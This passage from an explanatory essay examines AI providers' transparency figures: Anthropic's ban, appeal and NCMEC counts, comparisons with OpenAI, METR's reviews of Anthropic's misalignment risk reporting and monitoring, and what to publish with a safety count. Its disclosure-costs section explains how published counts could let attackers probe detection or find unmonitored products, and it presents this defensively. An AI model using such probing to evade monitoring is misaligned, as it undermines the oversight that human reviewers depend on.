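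| Changed counting | The number of bans next to the number of distinct accounts |

Anthropic expanded its stated grounds for a ban, but too early to explain the later jump. In August 2025, it named only its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. That addition coincides with the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. The July 2026 page lists the same grounds as the January one, so these policies would explain the later rise only if Anthropic began enforcing them more strictly or rewrote them. Elsewhere on the Hub, Anthropic says it regularly updates the Usage Policy and its detection methods, but it doesn't date the updates.

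The appeals offer some evidence about the other causes. If Anthropic had only gained users, both ratios in the table should have stayed about the same. Appeals per ban did, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. So either the kinds of accounts Anthropic banned or its handling of appeals had changed.

Bulk sign-ups don't easily explain the extra 10 million bans either. If those bans had all hit automated accounts whose operators never appealed, there would still have been roughly 52,000 appeals, or about 0.5 per 100 bans, but there were 398,000. Operators can automate appeals too, so bulk sign-ups could still be a large part of the total.

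Both ratios could result from a new detection system that made more mistakes, or from a larger or more lenient appeals team working on the same mix of bans as before. The published figures aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart, and several causes may have acted together.

A fault that copied records is less likely, because copies barely affect a count of distinct accounts. But the page doesn't specify how Anthropic counts an account that it bans, reinstates and bans again. Jodel, a social app, deals with this by publishing both the number of enforcement actions on accounts and the number of unique accounts, so readers can compare them. In its report for the second half of 2025, the two fell by 69% and 68%, so the choice of count hardly affected the result.

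Anthropic introduced user profiles for resellers' customers in October 2026, too late to affect the figure of 11.4 million. The profiles could raise the figure for the second half of the year.

### Appeals and bans may concern different accounts

The 42,000 overturned bans are about 10.6% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is Anthropic's error rate, though a critic might quote the first as one and a defender the second.

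The 0.4% leaves out wrongly banned users who never appealed. Applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal than spammers are. The true rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 10.6%, or outside that range. Anthropic could estimate it by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not. If they found 40 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimate would be 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points.

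The three totals may also describe different groups of accounts. A user banned in December 2025 could have appealed in January and won in March, and would then count toward the 2026 totals for appeals and overturned bans but not the total for bans. Some appeals from June would still have been undecided at the end of the month. If 98,000 of the 398,000 appeals were undecided, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14%. The remedy is to follow each month's bans for a fixed time, such as 90 days, and publish how many led to an appeal and how many of those appeals succeeded.

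### A gap of 254 in the child safety reports

Anthropic also publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC. It gives a total of 15,079 for the first half of 2026 and lists three categories: 12,614 reports from matching files against known abuse material, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 about other conduct, such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 (1.7%) short of the total.

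The figures are exact, so rounding can't explain the difference, and the page doesn't explain it. The total may, for example, include a type of report that the list leaves out, such as follow-ups to earlier reports, or Anthropic may have compiled the total and the categories on different days. The gap is a reason to ask Anthropic which reports the categories exclude, but it isn't evidence of misreporting.

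Anthropic's earlier pages gave the number of "pieces of content" reported to NCMEC, which was 421, then 613, then 5,005. The July 2026 page instead gives the number of reports, 15,079. One report can contain many pieces of content, so the difference between 5,005 and 15,079 doesn't measure growth.

The number of reports can grow much faster than the amount of content reported. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of a news article, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports grew 79-fold, while the content in them grew 23-fold.

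The counts of 613 and 5,005 use the same unit, but Anthropic's description of its methods changed between them. In August 2025 it mentioned only matching known material, and in January 2026 it added "detection classifiers". The new classifiers probably explain only part of the increase, because the classifier for new material accounts for only about 14% of the categorised reports in 2026. If its share was similar in late 2025, it found about 700 of the 5,005 pieces. Most of the rise would then have come from matching, perhaps because people uploaded more images or because Anthropic checked more of them.

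### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's page for the same half-year covers fewer topics, but its child safety figures are easier to interpret.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, appeals and overturned bans | All three | None on its transparency page |
| Reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content in those reports | Not given | 126,226 |
| Reports by detection method | Yes | No |

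OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 also explains its counting rules. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, it counts supplements to earlier reports, and it can count a file again if the file turns up in another account. The totals therefore don't show how many distinct offenders or images there were. In early 2026, OpenAI sent 371 more reports than pieces of content. If it adds up the pieces report by report, at least 371 reports contained no file.

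OpenAI reported about eight times as often as Anthropic, but this is poor evidence that its users are eight times as likely to break the law, because neither company publishes its totals with the number of users or uploads it checked. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for different reasons, which is part of why the national surge in such reports was so hard to interpret. Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but, as Briefly notes, not how many of them concern AI.

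OpenAI's figures on government requests are a better model. For the second half of 2025, the company lists 224 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 in which it disclosed data, and 307 accounts affected. A reader can see that one request may cover several accounts and that OpenAI didn't always disclose data.

The EU's Digital Services Act might eventually make providers easier to compare, because it sets a common template for content moderation reports. So far the reports differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months, from May to December 2025, and only some features of its Claude.ai service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the full year. Anthropic writes that the template "is not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

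The same law may provide a common denominator. OpenAI publishes the average number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search features each month, according to its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). But the number of search users can't serve as the denominator for violations that happen elsewhere in ChatGPT.

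### What an outsider can test

Sums, units and the denominators in headlines take a few minutes to check. *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) covers accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The 67% is 560 of the 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and 67% of those would be about 970,000 accounts. The percentage would apply to all bans only if Anthropic had picked the 832 at random.

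An analyst can look for silent revisions by comparing saved copies of a page. A web copy of Anthropic's August 2025 page has the same ban, appeal and child safety figures as the archived PDF, so there is no sign of a revision between the two. This comparison can't show whether Anthropic's internal count for that period has changed since.

Outsiders can also look for sudden changes in a series around the date when a company released a model, changed a classifier or rewrote a rule, but they need frequent data to do this. A half-yearly total doesn't show whether bans rose gradually from January or jumped in one week of June, so outsiders can't use Anthropic's four ban figures to link the rise to a particular release. They could run this test with weekly figures, even if Anthropic published them six months late.

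The organisation that receives reports sometimes keeps its own count, which an analyst can compare with a provider's. NCMEC evidently counts reports by sender, since it attributed 17 million of them, 81% of the total, to eight companies (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* covers the calendar year, so the analyst would first need to add the provider's two half-year figures. Anthropic's add up to 5,618 for 2025, but they count pieces of content, so the analyst would also need the number of reports Anthropic sent.

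Outsiders can also create test cases. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland and reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers from one account. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks and didn't say which one. This is a fair test of whether users hear back, though 20 reports from one account can't establish the reply rate for all users. The test also can't show whether OpenAI recorded the other 19 reports, because a company can log and count a complaint without answering it.

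### What requires inside access

No outside test would have found the missing classifier flags that led Anthropic to correct its February risk rating, because the public page would have looked the same whether the contractors had triggered no flags or Anthropic had recorded none. Sending test events through every route would have exposed the fault, but that requires the company's permission. Explaining the 11.4 million bans similarly requires account histories and classifier versions.

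Reviews by METR, the independent evaluator, show that reviewers can have different levels of inside access. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they could judge its argument but couldn't recount the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the review as questioning Anthropic's methods but agreeing that the risk was low. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

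For an earlier review, METR (2026) had somewhat more material, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to about two dozen questions. Reviewers who see a great deal may still be unable to publish it. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

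Someone judging an audited safety count should therefore ask what the auditors saw, whether they could test the raw records, and whether their conclusion depends on anything that readers can't see. Even preparing for an audit can be useful, since that is how Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident.

### The costs of disclosure

Detailed counts can expose people. A company-wide total of 193 reports identifies nobody, but a table by month, country and type of offence might contain a cell with a single report, which neighbours or journalists could connect to a known arrest. Publishers often hide small cells for this reason. If they hide only one, readers can recover it by subtracting the others from the total, so publishers have to hide a second cell or merge categories, which makes the sums harder to check.

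Counts can also help abusers. They could use a breakdown of coverage by product to find the product with the least monitoring, and the retention period to work out how slowly to spread out a campaign. If counts are published frequently, an attacker could also send 1,000 requests in a distinctive style and check whether the next day's total rose by 1,000. Rounding the figures and publishing them some months late makes this much harder, and the figures remain nearly as useful for studying trends. Anthropic also omits some details of its monitoring from its public risk report, as ai.rud.is notes.

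Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Openness also puts a provider at a disadvantage, because one that publishes 42,000 overturned bans faces questions that a provider with no such figure avoids. Requiring all providers to report the same information would reduce that disadvantage.

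Despite these drawbacks, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

A publisher can avoid much of the conflict between transparency and security by describing how it produced a safety count while withholding details that would help people evade detection. Stating that reviewers read a random 9% of flagged requests helps analysts a great deal and attackers very little. The classifier's thresholds and its performance on particular attacks are better shared only with vetted auditors.

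### What to publish with a count

Eight items should accompany any safety count:

- the unit, including how repeats within a conversation count
- coverage, with a list of the traffic that nobody monitored
- completeness, measured on the safety records themselves
- the sampling rate for each group of records
- the rule for removing duplicates
- the cut-off date for late records and verdicts
- an interval, with the sources of error that it includes
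- the revision policy

METR (2026) is a good example of the last item. When METR updated its review of another part of Anthropic's February report, it kept the original online next to the new version and described the differences in an appendix.

In the earlier case, where a classifier flags 5,450 of the day's million requests, the invented service might publish the following statement.

> On 2 November 2026 (UTC), users sent the service about 450 requests that broke its usage rules, or 0.045% of 1,000,000 requests. The 95% interval is 320 to 570 and includes sampling error only. A request counts only if its newest message breaks the rules, so a message that later requests repeat as part of the conversation counts once. The service removes duplicate records with the same request identifier. A classifier checked every request made through the app and the public API. The figure excludes staff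 and contractor traffic, and violations that the classifier missed. In tests, it misses about one in ten. The classifier flagged 5,450 requests, and 5,423 of those records (99.5%) reached the store. Reviewers read a random 500 of them and confirmed 41 violations. The estimate assumes that the 27 missing records resembled the rest. The figure includes verdicts up to 16 November. The service will recalculate it after 90 days, keep this version online and explain any change. It last changed its rules on 1 September and its classifier on 12 October.

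A reader can repeat the main calculation, since 41/500 × 5,450 is about 447. The interval also helps the reader judge changes between days. If the service reported 550 violations for the following day, using a sample of the same size, the difference of 100 would be about as large as its standard error, so it would be weak evidence that users had broken the rules more often.
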